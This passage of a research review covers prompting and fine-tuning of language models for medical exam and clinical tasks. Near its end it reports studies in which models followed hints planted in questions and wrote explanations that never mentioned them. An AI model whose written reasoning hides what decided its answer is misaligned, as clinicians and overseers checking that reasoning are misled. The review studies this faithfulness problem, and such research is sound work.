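where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is small. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the full table has about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. A variant called QLoRA also stores the original parameters at lower precision to save memory.

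In *Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs*, Le, Gong and colleagues (2025) used QLoRA to train four open models on PubMedQA. They trained each model in two separate runs, one on examples with written steps and one on examples without them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after | Steps, before | Steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
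| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 71.0 | 67.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.8 | 68.8 | 72.8 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 78.0 |

Training without steps helped all four models. Training with steps helped the two smallest, did not help the largest, and lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by more than five points. The accompanying text states that every model improved after training, which is inconsistent with these results. With 500 test questions, most of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

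Even the largest gain may have little to do with medical knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B reached 72.8% on PubMedQA after training, but Zhan and colleagues reached 74.8% with the same model by prompting alone. PubMedQA supplies the abstract, so a model mainly has to read it and judge when the evidence is weak enough to answer "maybe". A better prompt might have produced the same gain without training.

Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, varied the prompt, the training and the model in a single experiment. The task was to decide whether a clinical trial report supports or contradicts a statement. For example, a report might give one group 0.04 mg of a drug per kg of body weight and another group 0.01 mg per kg, with the statement that everyone in the first group receives a higher dose than anyone in the second. If patients weigh between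 40 and 150 kg, the lowest possible dose in the first group is 1.6 mg and the highest in the second is 1.5 mg, so the statement holds.

The researchers used four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and five prompts. One asked for the answer only, and the others asked for a chain of thought, a draft that the model then criticised, reasoning mixed with search actions, or a translation into symbols. GPT-4o-mini answered training questions with each prompt, and the researchers used LoRA to train each small model on 500 of GPT-4o-mini's correct responses.

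The chain-of-thought prompt gave the best average score, followed by the prompt with search actions. LoRA raised the F1 score by 8 to 12 points with every prompt except the answer-only one. The best small model ended up 7.1 points behind GPT-4o-mini. Part of the gain came from better formatting, because the trained models gave a valid answer in the required format more than 97% of the time.

Jullien and colleagues report that the prompt explains 44% of the variance in scores, LoRA 36% and the choice of model 51%. These add up to more than 100% because they are partial shares. Each compares one factor only with the variation that no factor explains:

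$$\eta^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squared differences from the mean. If the residual sum is set to 1, the prompt's sum is 0.44/0.56 ≈ 0.79, LoRA's is 0.36/0.64 ≈ 0.56 and the model's is 0.51/0.49 ≈ 1.04, for a total of about 3.39. If the factors simply add up, the prompt accounts for about 23% of the total variance, LoRA for 17%, the model for 31% and the residual for the rest. The factors rank in the same order as in their partial shares, but none dominates. For models this small, the prompt mattered at least as much as the training.

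### Finding complications after surgery

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study the same question with real hospital records in *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*. Their models had to find and grade 22 possible complications, such as pneumonia or a leak where the surgeon had joined the bowel, from surgical patients' records. The prompt contained the European diagnostic criteria for each complication. The team developed the system on 146 patients at one Chinese hospital and tested it on 102 at another.

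Asking for reasoning before the diagnosis significantly improved the general models but not the reasoning models. This result is more favorable to written reasoning than what Wu, Xie and colleagues found on clinical text, possibly because the prompts here included diagnostic criteria, whereas theirs contained no definitions. Gao and colleagues then read the errors and added rules to the prompt, for example that a rise in creatinine after a kidney transplant is not acute kidney injury. Most of the resulting gains were not significant.

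A model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run itself, scored higher when it answered a separate question about each of the 22 complications instead of looking for all of them at once. At the second hospital, this change raised its F1 score by 0.256 and LoRA fine-tuning added 0.103, for a total rise from 0.28 to 0.64. Human experts scored 0.69, and an 8-billion-parameter model given the same changes scored above 0.70.

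Breaking up the task therefore accounted for about 70% of the small model's improvement, but it required the model to read each record up to 22 times. The LoRA estimate is also less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.186. These results suggest that prompting can be a suitable way to adapt a model, and that what the prompt asks the model to do matters much more than its wording.

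### Medical models against their general versions

The fairest test of medical training compares a medical model with the general model it came from. *Medmarks* includes several such pairs and ranks models by win rate, roughly the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. On tasks with a checkable answer, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma scored 0.378, against 0.321 for the general Gemma 3 of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, MedGemma scored 0.502 and Gemma 3 scored 0.461. For another medical model, AntAngelMed, the paper's text reports a gain from 0.517 to 0.552, but one of its tables lists nearly the same scores for the two models, 0.489 and 0.487.

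Medical training seems to help mostly small models, and mostly on tasks where the general model has room to improve. Baichuan-M3, a medical model built on the already strong Qwen3 235B, did slightly worse than Qwen3 on checkable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) and clearly better on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). Other language models graded the open-ended answers, so some of that advantage may come from style.

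### What reinforcement learning adds

Fine-tuning on written examples teaches a model to imitate somebody's chains of thought. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with checkable answers. The model writes several chains for a question, a program scores each final answer, and training makes the successful chains more likely. In a basic version, the change to the parameters is proportional to

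$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(R_i - \bar{R}\right) \nabla \log p(z_i \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the question, $z_i$ is one of the $k$ sampled chains with its answer, and $R_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. $\bar{R}$ is the average reward, and the last term is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make $z_i$ more likely. Suppose that one of four chains is right. The average is 0.25, so the right chain gets a weight of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

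Nobody has to write the chains, so the model can develop habits that don't appear in any exemplar, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. But as with Medprompt's filter, a chain that contains a false medical statement passes if it ends on the right option.

Medical question sets can be used for this kind of training. *Medmarks* packages eight of its sets for the purpose, including MedQA and MedCalc-Bench, and reports a short trial with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model was rewarded for the right number on one set and the right letter on another, and on a third a language model judged its diagnosis.

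### o1-preview against Medprompt

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely available model trained to reason. In their follow-up to the Medprompt study, Nori and colleagues gave it medical questions with a plain prompt and no examples.

| Question set | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt (%) | o1-preview, plain prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.2 | 96.0 |
| MedMCQA (development set) | 79.1 | 83.9 |
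| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7 | 98.2 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 95.8 | 93.6 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 95.2 | 97.0 |

On MedQA, o1-preview got about 51 questions wrong, compared with about 125 for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, and it cost less to run. On the Japanese exam, o1-preview's lead was larger on long questions with patient histories than on short ones, as would be expected if the reasoning itself was helping.

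The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1-preview was also a newer model. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 84.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt, against 78.9% for the first GPT-4, so other improvements in newer models account for some of the gain.

Nori and colleagues then tried the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview, running each three times to allow for random variation. Adding five exemplars lowered its MedQA score significantly, and on most other test sets it made no difference or lowered scores. A longer prompt with a detailed task description helped slightly. Voting over runs with shuffled answer options helped on every set, but with five runs of o1-preview the MedQA test cost about $500, ten times as much as GPT-4o with Medprompt.

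They also showed that a prompt can change how much a reasoning model reasons. One prompt claimed that the user was in an emergency and needed an answer as fast as possible, and another told the model to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt led to longer reasoning and generally higher accuracy.

*Medmarks* offers a cleaner test, because OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have a setting for reasoning effort. Raising it from medium to high improved results on nearly every set, with PubMedQA among the exceptions. In most model families, the reasoning versions also did better than the ordinary ones, but in Mistral's Ministral family they did worse. The models wrote longer chains for the questions they got wrong. Since more effort raised accuracy overall, hard questions probably cause the long chains, a possibility that Wu, Xie and colleagues could not exclude for clinical notes.

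### Scores in late 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran 14 models in September 2026 with one prompt for all of them. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 87.5 |
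| MedGemma 27B | 92.0 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.6 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 58.4 | 77.8 | 57.4 |

Qwen 3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters, scores higher on MedQA with an ordinary prompt than GPT-4 did with Medprompt, but it is five points behind on MedMCQA. Recall matters more on MedMCQA, and a small model has less room to store facts.

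The MedGemma results should be treated with caution. Google reports 55.7% on MedMCQA for the 4-billion-parameter model, 17 points lower than Nananukul and Kejriwal found. They accessed the two MedGemma models through an outside service, so they may not have tested the exact model Google described.

The top scores on MedQA and MedMCQA are no higher than those of o1-preview two years earlier. This probably reflects the tests more than the models. Nori and colleagues note that Google researchers found some MedQA questions with wrong answer keys or missing information. On PubMedQA, the best score has barely changed since 2023, and a single human expert agrees with the official answers only 78% of the time. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) also treats both sets as too close to their ceiling to distinguish the leading models.

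According to Bruce (2026), Darwin, a model from OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for clinicians, scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026 (*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If some of the answer keys are wrong, a model can get every question right only by giving the same wrong answers, so a perfect score is a doubtful measure of medical reasoning.

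General models have also done well against such specialised tools. The Claude Fable 5 paper cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 all did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, both on MedQA and on real questions from physicians. That study predates Darwin. Performance still depends on the language of the question, particularly for open models. In *HealMed* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 87% on MedQA questions in its best language and 35% in its worst.

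### What a prompt can still add

Exemplars and the instruction to think step by step now add little to the strongest models, which reason without being asked to. Voting still has some value because even strong models remain sensitive to the order of the options. When *Medmarks* shuffled the options of one small set of questions between runs, Grok 4's accuracy varied by 11 points, compared with 2 when the order was fixed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied by 5 points with shuffling and by 2 or 3 without.

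Voting among different models is a poor substitute for repeated runs of a good one. Nananukul and Kejriwal had 12 models vote on 3,076 questions and got 88.0%, against 88.3% for the best single model. Even the best group of four, which they picked after seeing the results, gained only 1.1 points and cost about three times as much.

Prompts can still supply task information that a model can't infer, such as how confident it should be before reporting an error in a hospital note. GPT-5 reasons without being prompted to, but it improved a good deal with a GEPA-written prompt that specified the required confidence.

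## Whether gains on exam questions carry over to clinical work

The best evidence for well-composed prompts comes from exam questions, where Medprompt raised GPT-4's accuracy above 90% on MedQA. Studies that compare prompts on clinical tasks give little evidence that the prompts that raise exam scores also improve clinical decisions, so a hospital has little basis for choosing a prompt by its score on a public question set. The best prompt often changes from one task to the next within a single study, although many of these studies are too small to measure the differences well.

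### How clinical tasks differ from exam questions

Unlike exam questions, many clinical tasks require several right answers, and deciding how many to give is part of the task. A doctor who orders tests for a breathless patient can leave out one that matters, or add several that delay treatment and find nothing. A good differential diagnosis may include an unlikely condition because missing it could kill the patient.

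When a question has several right answers, a prompt can raise a model's recall, the share of right answers it finds, just by making it choose more options. Suppose the right list has five conditions and a model names three of them. Its recall is 3/5, or 60%. If it also names four wrong conditions, its recall is still 60%, but its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is only 3/7, or about 43%. A prompt can't raise scores this way on exam questions, where the model always picks one option.

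### Five decisions about the same patients

In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi tested Medprompt on 36 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case describes the patient's history, symptoms and examination findings, then presents up to five decisions in a fixed order. The model chose each answer from a list of options. Before each decision, it received the right answers to all the earlier ones, so an early mistake could not affect a later choice.

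The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, first with a basic prompt and then with Medprompt.

| Decision | Cases | Score with the basic prompt | Effect of Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 36 | Moderate to fairly high | Lower for most models |
| Essential immediate steps | 10 | Moderate to fairly high | Mixed |
| Relevant diagnostic tests | 21 | Lowest of the five | Higher for all three models |
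| Final diagnosis | 33 | Nearly perfect | Not tested |
| Treatment | 31 | Moderate to fairly high | Lower for most models |

The final diagnosis is the decision most like an exam question, because it has one right answer and the prompt already includes the test results. The models had almost no room to improve on it. They had the most trouble choosing tests, when the evidence is still incomplete.

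Medprompt helped most with that choice, raising GPT-4o's score from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama's by 17.9 points and Gemini's by 13.5. But on differential diagnosis, GPT-4o's score fell by about 15 points. Only a few of the differences between prompts were statistically significant.

Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that a long prompt with several solved cases can distract a model from the current case, while a model without a good strategy of its own benefits from the added structure. Their scores can't confirm this, because they base their conclusions on recall, although they also calculated precision. GPT-4o may have scored higher on test selection by ordering more tests, and lower on differential diagnosis by listing fewer conditions.

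The division of cases also affects the comparison. For each decision, about 30% of the cases supplied exemplars and the rest formed the test set. A case could become an exemplar if a model's step-by-step answer to it was right, and generally went into the test set if the answer was wrong. The test set therefore contained a disproportionate number of cases on which step-by-step reasoning, which Medprompt relies on, had already failed. This makes the gain on tests more impressive and the loss on differential diagnosis less convincing.

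The sample was also small, with about 15 cases left to evaluate the choice of tests and about 25 to evaluate differential diagnosis. This probably also explains why the nearest exemplars did not reliably beat random ones. Medprompt had thousands of solved questions to search for MedQA, but here it chose its three exemplars from about 11 stored cases for differential diagnosis and about six for the choice of tests. For immediate steps there were only about three stored cases, so the nearest three and a random three were the same.

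Chai and Zomorrodi also switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning to match the other two models, which don't reason before answering. Exemplars lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA, so a current model might gain less on tests than these three did. Chai and Zomorrodi's study is reasonable evidence that a method's exam gains don't predict its effect on each clinical decision, but its individual figures are uncertain.

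### Prompts compared on real patients

In *Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on the discharge summaries of 11,329 patients from a Chinese hospital. They hid the recorded diagnosis and asked the models to name the type of diabetes and decide whether the patient had diabetic kidney disease or metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that includes high blood pressure and obesity. They tried four prompts: a direct question, a question with a reference guide, a list of diagnostic criteria, and instructions to analyse the case step by step.

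The direct question worked best on average for identifying the type of diabetes. DeepSeek-V3 classified 95.2% of patients correctly with it, but 90.5% of all patients had type 2, so always answering "type 2" would have done nearly as well. With this prompt, the model misclassified 61% of patients with gestational diabetes as type 2. The step-by-step prompt helped it recognise the rarer types. On a balanced sample of 46 patients per type, DeepSeek-V3 with the step-by-step prompt had the highest score of any model, 77.4%.

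Step-by-step prompting gave the best average results for metabolic syndrome but generally did worse than simpler prompts for kidney disease. The diagnostic rules may explain the difference. A patient has metabolic syndrome if at least three of five criteria hold, such as a triglyceride level above a threshold, so a model can work through them as a checklist. Diagnosing kidney disease requires raised albumin in the urine for more than three months and no other kidney disease that could explain it. The two urine measurements were missing from 64% and 59% of the records, and reasoning cannot recover missing measurements.

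Yang and colleagues consider the missing values a primary cause of the errors, but their figures suggest the opposite. The measurement was missing from 64% of all records but only 52% of those the model got wrong, so the model was about 1.65 times as likely to be wrong when the value was present as when it was absent. Most patients without the test probably didn't have kidney disease, and the model correctly answered no by default.

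The best F1 scores were 0.570 for kidney disease and 0.650 for metabolic syndrome. Always answering yes would give about 0.35 and 0.50. Some of the apparent errors may come from the answer key, because a program created it by searching the admission diagnosis for keywords. If a doctor didn't write "metabolic syndrome", the patient counted as not having it, even if they met three criteria. The 95% confidence intervals are only about 0.013 either way because there were so many patients, but they don't account for errors in the answer key. All the patients came from one department of one hospital.

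Step-by-step prompting looks less useful when compared with a good plain prompt. In *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology*, Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the records of 42 patients with newly diagnosed pancreatic cancer and asked it to predict whether a hospital's panel of specialists had chosen surgery, palliative treatment, or neoadjuvant chemotherapy, which aims to make later surgery possible. With a basic prompt, the model was right for 28 patients (66.7%). With a prompt that also defined the three options, it was right for 33 (78.6%). Step-by-step prompting with a vote over seven samples also produced 33 correct predictions, so the extra reasoning did not improve on the definitions.

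Even the five-patient gain is uncertain, because the rise in accuracy from 73.3% to 86.7% on the 30 patients for whom the researchers ran every prompt was not statistically significant (p = 0.219). With either of the better prompts, the model also missed all seven patients whom the panel had selected for neoadjuvant chemotherapy. With solved cases in the prompt, it found all three such patients in the smaller test set, but it wrongly put 12 others in the same group, and its accuracy fell to 56.7%. As with error detection in notes, the prompt mostly changed how readily the model gave a particular answer.

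Prompts helped more on two narrower tasks. *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models* evaluates Llama 3.3 70B on 142 reports. RECIST is a set of criteria that classify a tumour's response to treatment largely by the percentage change in its measured size. Step-by-step prompting with voting was right 81% of the time, compared with 72% for a plain prompt. That fits the view that steps help with calculation, though the design doesn't separate the effect of the steps from that of the voting. *Automated Identification of Nursing Diagnoses and Interventions From Nursing Records* reports a much larger gain from exemplars. Four models matched intensive-care notes to a standard list of nursing diagnoses, and exemplars raised their F1 scores from 0.07–0.22 to 0.43–0.78. Exemplars probably show a model how to use the list, which an instruction alone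 can't convey.

### Oral diagnosis against specialists

Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro under different prompts with two oral medicine specialists on 300 mouth lesions from three Egyptian clinics. For each lesion, the model and the specialists saw a photograph and a short case history and gave up to three diagnoses with probabilities. Biopsy results served as the correct answers.

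| Method | Right diagnosis ranked first (%) | Right diagnosis in the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 49 | 70 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 55 | 82 |
| Prompt to criticise and revise its answer | 49 | 73 |
| Two specialists, combined | 61 | 76 |

The overall differences were not significant (p = 0.41 for the first diagnosis). The specialists did significantly better than the best prompt only on easy cases, where they were right 89% of the time and the model 43% to 68%.

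However, the statistics don't fit a sample of 300. The step-by-step prompt's six-point lead over the direct prompt would be 18 of 300 cases, but in the significance test the two prompts differed on only six. The step-by-step prompt did better on four of these and the direct prompt on two. That net gain of two cases equals six points only if there were about 33 cases in total. All eight percentages in the table also match whole numbers out of 33, such as 20 for the specialists' first diagnosis and 18 for the step-by-step prompt's. The tests therefore seem to have covered 33 cases. With 300, the specialists' 12-point lead over the direct prompt would very likely have been significant.

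Gemini 2.5 Pro may have reasoned in much the same way under each prompt. It reasons before answering by default, so all three conditions probably included some reasoning. The step-by-step prompt told it to reason silently and print only its diagnoses, so there was no chain of thought to read. Blinded pathologists did rate the step-by-step lists significantly higher than the direct ones, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale that covers clarity and plausibility as well as correctness.

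Much of the work on real patients doesn't vary the prompt. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a study of diagnosis in emergency intensive care, used one zero-shot prompt for all four models because the researchers reasoned that clinicians expect a tool to work without prompt engineering. That is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't show whether a better prompt would have changed the diagnoses.

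### Evaluations built to go beyond exams

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on licensing-exam questions and 45% to 69% on benchmarks that simulate practice. The difference between these scores doesn't measure a loss of ability, because the tests use different scales and no one knows how a good doctor would score on most of them. A better comparison cited in the review uses only diagnostic accuracy, which was 82% on written case descriptions and 62.7% when the model had to get the information by talking with the patient.

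The best-known benchmark of this kind is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians listed what a good answer to each conversation should include or avoid, and a language model checks answers against these lists. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they did not reliably recognise emergencies or ask for missing information.

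HealthBench scores depend heavily on which model grades the answers. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), Ren, Fan and colleagues had two models grade the same Qwen2.5-7B answers to 500 conversations. GPT-4.1, the official grader, gave an average of 0.247, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave 0.420. That 17-point difference is about twice Medprompt's total gain on MedQA. A comparison of two prompts on HealthBench is therefore fair only if the same model grades both.

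Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench to score answers without a judge. It uses 1,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised American records, and tests models on two tasks, filling in missing medication and choosing procedures. Each question has eight options, and more than one can be right. The best model, GPT-5, scored 64.1%. The answer key is what the hospital did, so a model loses marks for a different choice even if it was medically reasonable.

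The researchers also ran small models on both MedQA and MR-Bench. The table pairs three medical models with the general models they came from.

| Model | MedQA (%) | MR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 46.2 | 37.1 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 59.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 58.2 | 40.4 |
| m1-7B (medical) | 71.9 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 51.8 | 28.5 |
| MedS³-8B (medical) | 68.4 | 43.3 |

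All three medical models did much better on the exam, but only the one built on Llama also did better on the hospital tasks in MR-Bench. Across the 19 small models with scores on both, the correlation is about 0.57, so exam scores account for roughly a third of the variation on MR-Bench. Exam scores can roughly show which model is better, but they are poor at predicting whether a particular improvement will carry over. MR-Bench does not compare prompts, so this evidence is about training.

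The same is true of *Medmarks*, which uses one prompt per benchmark. It ranked Gemini 3 Pro Preview first on tasks with a checkable answer and eighth of 12 models on open-ended ones.

### A benchmark that does compare prompts

In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) varied the prompt on a benchmark of 1,268 invented patients with several hospital visits each. Ten physicians who saw a mixture of real and invented records told them apart only 53% of the time.

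Before the main experiment, the researchers tried four prompts on 75 items with GPT 5.3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large. The first was zero-shot and the second was few-shot. The third, a step-by-step prompt, added a sequence of reasoning steps for the task to the few-shot prompt. The fourth added standard medical names and codes for what was in the record. The table gives average scores over the three models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

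| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot with steps | Standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the patient's diagnoses | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Summarising the record | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Finding the relevant passages | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Working out why a doctor ordered a scan | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

A different prompt did best on each task. The step-by-step prompt differs from the few-shot one only in its steps, so comparing their columns shows the effect of the reasoning. Adding steps lowered the score in nine of the 12 combinations of model and task, left it unchanged in one and raised it in two, both with Mistral Large, the smallest model. Because these steps were specific to the task, the result is stronger evidence against step-by-step prompting than the losses from a bare instruction on clinical text. But with only 75 items, differences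 of two or three points could be due to chance.

Standard terms improved the summaries of all three models, much as adding the formula improved medical calculations. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counts findings that come from the same standard vocabularies.

How the model got its information affected its diagnosis score more than the wording of the prompt did. GPT 5.3's score rose from 0.705 to 0.841 when it searched the record itself with a set of tools, while the best and worst prompts for the same task differed by only 0.067. Park and colleagues also gave 13 of the patients to seven physicians, whose diagnosis scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.66. The physicians differed too much for the benchmark to define a passing score.

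*Synthetic Hospital* does not closely resemble a real hospital because it assembles its patients from exam-style questions and does not simulate the missing or contradictory entries that are common in real records.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No study so far has tested the same prompts on exam and clinical versions of the same cases. That would be the most direct test. Researchers would take real admissions from after the models' training data ends and cut each record off at the moment of a decision, with its gaps left in. A clinician would then rewrite each case as an exam question with the relevant facts and one right option. Let $E$ be the accuracy on the exam version and $C$ the accuracy on the clinical version, each with a direct prompt and with a new prompt. The quantity of interest is

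$$D = (C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{direct}}) - (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{direct}})$$

If the new prompt adds eight points on the exam version and three on the clinical version, $D$ (the clinical gain minus the exam gain) is −5, so five of the eight points did not carry over.

The number of cases $n$ needed to detect a difference of $d$ between two prompts on the same cases is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{d^2}$$

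where $q$ is the share of cases that only one of the prompts gets right. The constant gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. In the *Radiology* quiz cases $q$ was about 0.13, and in the MedGemma experiment about 0.30. With $q = 0.2$ and $d = 0.05$, the formula gives 628 cases. Detecting a $D$ of five points takes about twice as many, or roughly 1,250, because the gain on each version has its own random error. The diabetes study had nine times that number of patients.

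The experiment would need at least four prompts: one that prevents any reasoning before the answer, a generic step-by-step instruction, a plain prompt that defines the task and its options, and the same plain prompt with steps added. The plain prompt is necessary because it did as well as reasoning with a vote in the pancreatic cancer study. The researchers should finalize the prompts beforehand on another hospital's cases, and test models with reasoning switched on and off where possible. Clinicians who don't know which prompt produced an answer should score it for omissions and unnecessary actions, and accept any choice that was reasonable at the time.

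If $D$ were close to zero, developers could keep using exam questions to choose prompts. If $D$ were clearly negative, hospitals would have to choose prompts using their own cases. If no prompt improved results on the clinical version but a model with more medical training did, that would suggest the model itself needs more medical knowledge.

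## Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

Written steps may be useful even when they don't raise accuracy, because a clinician can read and check them. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, argue that a model's reasons let clinicians work out why its suggestion differs from their own, and that this transparency builds trust. Savage and colleagues defended their clinical prompts on similar grounds. The argument is weaker if the steps don't show how the model reached its answer, because a clinician can then approve the reasoning and still miss whatever decided the answer.

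### Whether steps help doctors catch errors

The best evidence that written reasoning helps people check an answer comes from a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in free text, using a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought group scored 12.2 points higher than the group without AI, 9.7 points higher than the group with the list and 7.2 points higher than the group with the bare diagnosis.

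Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their view that the chains helped radiologists judge when to trust the advice. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with a chain and between 25.0% and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. The chain was safer than the list, with which they followed wrong advice at least 63% of the time, but no safer than the bare diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they accepted it as readily with a faulty chain (94.0%) as with a sound one (90.8%), so they were probably judging the diagnosis more than the reasoning.

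Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its steps and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference. But it made no significant difference on the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format.

### Faithfulness and how researchers test it

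Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether changing a step would change the answer, whether the answer depends on the steps at all, and whether the steps include every important factor. Suppose a model adds the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13 cm, and gets a perimeter of 30 cm. If someone adds a note to the prompt saying the sum is 32, and the model changes its last line to 32 without mentioning the note, its steps no longer explain its answer.

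Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods and checked the medical ones by hand. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 (40%) treated the chain of thought as an explanation of how the model had reached its answer, compared with 21.7% of all 1,000 papers.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option on a new question and wrote a justification that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Anthropic later ran a similar test on reasoning models by giving them a hint about the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

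In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the chain short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part they altered. Models relied on the chain much more for some tasks than for others, and larger models often relied on it less. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting reasoning built from sub-questions changed models' answers much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain did.

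### Hints and missing evidence in medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 100 MedQA questions. In one, they added a line to the question that named an option as the correct answer. When that option was wrong, the models responded as follows.

| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint (%) | Fall in accuracy (points) | Mentioned the hint |
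|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74 | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80 | 69 | 51% of cases |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | Almost never |

Afolabi and colleagues concede that models trained to follow instructions might be expected to obey such an explicit hint. Leaving out the hint matters more for checking, because a doctor reading ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanation could not tell that the hint had decided the answer. A suspected diagnosis in a referral letter could have a similar effect in a hospital.

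The position cue that had misled models in 2023 had little effect. After three exemplars in which B was the right answer, the models wrongly chose B in at most 2% of cases.

In another test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each step with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model had written its reasons after choosing its answer.

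That inference is weak, because the test changes the question but not the chain, and an exam case often has several findings that point to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A model could use all three findings and still recognise the disease from two. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But ChatGPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers to correct and 92 right ones to spoil, so its average accuracy still fell by 2 points.

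### Acute and chronic mountain sickness

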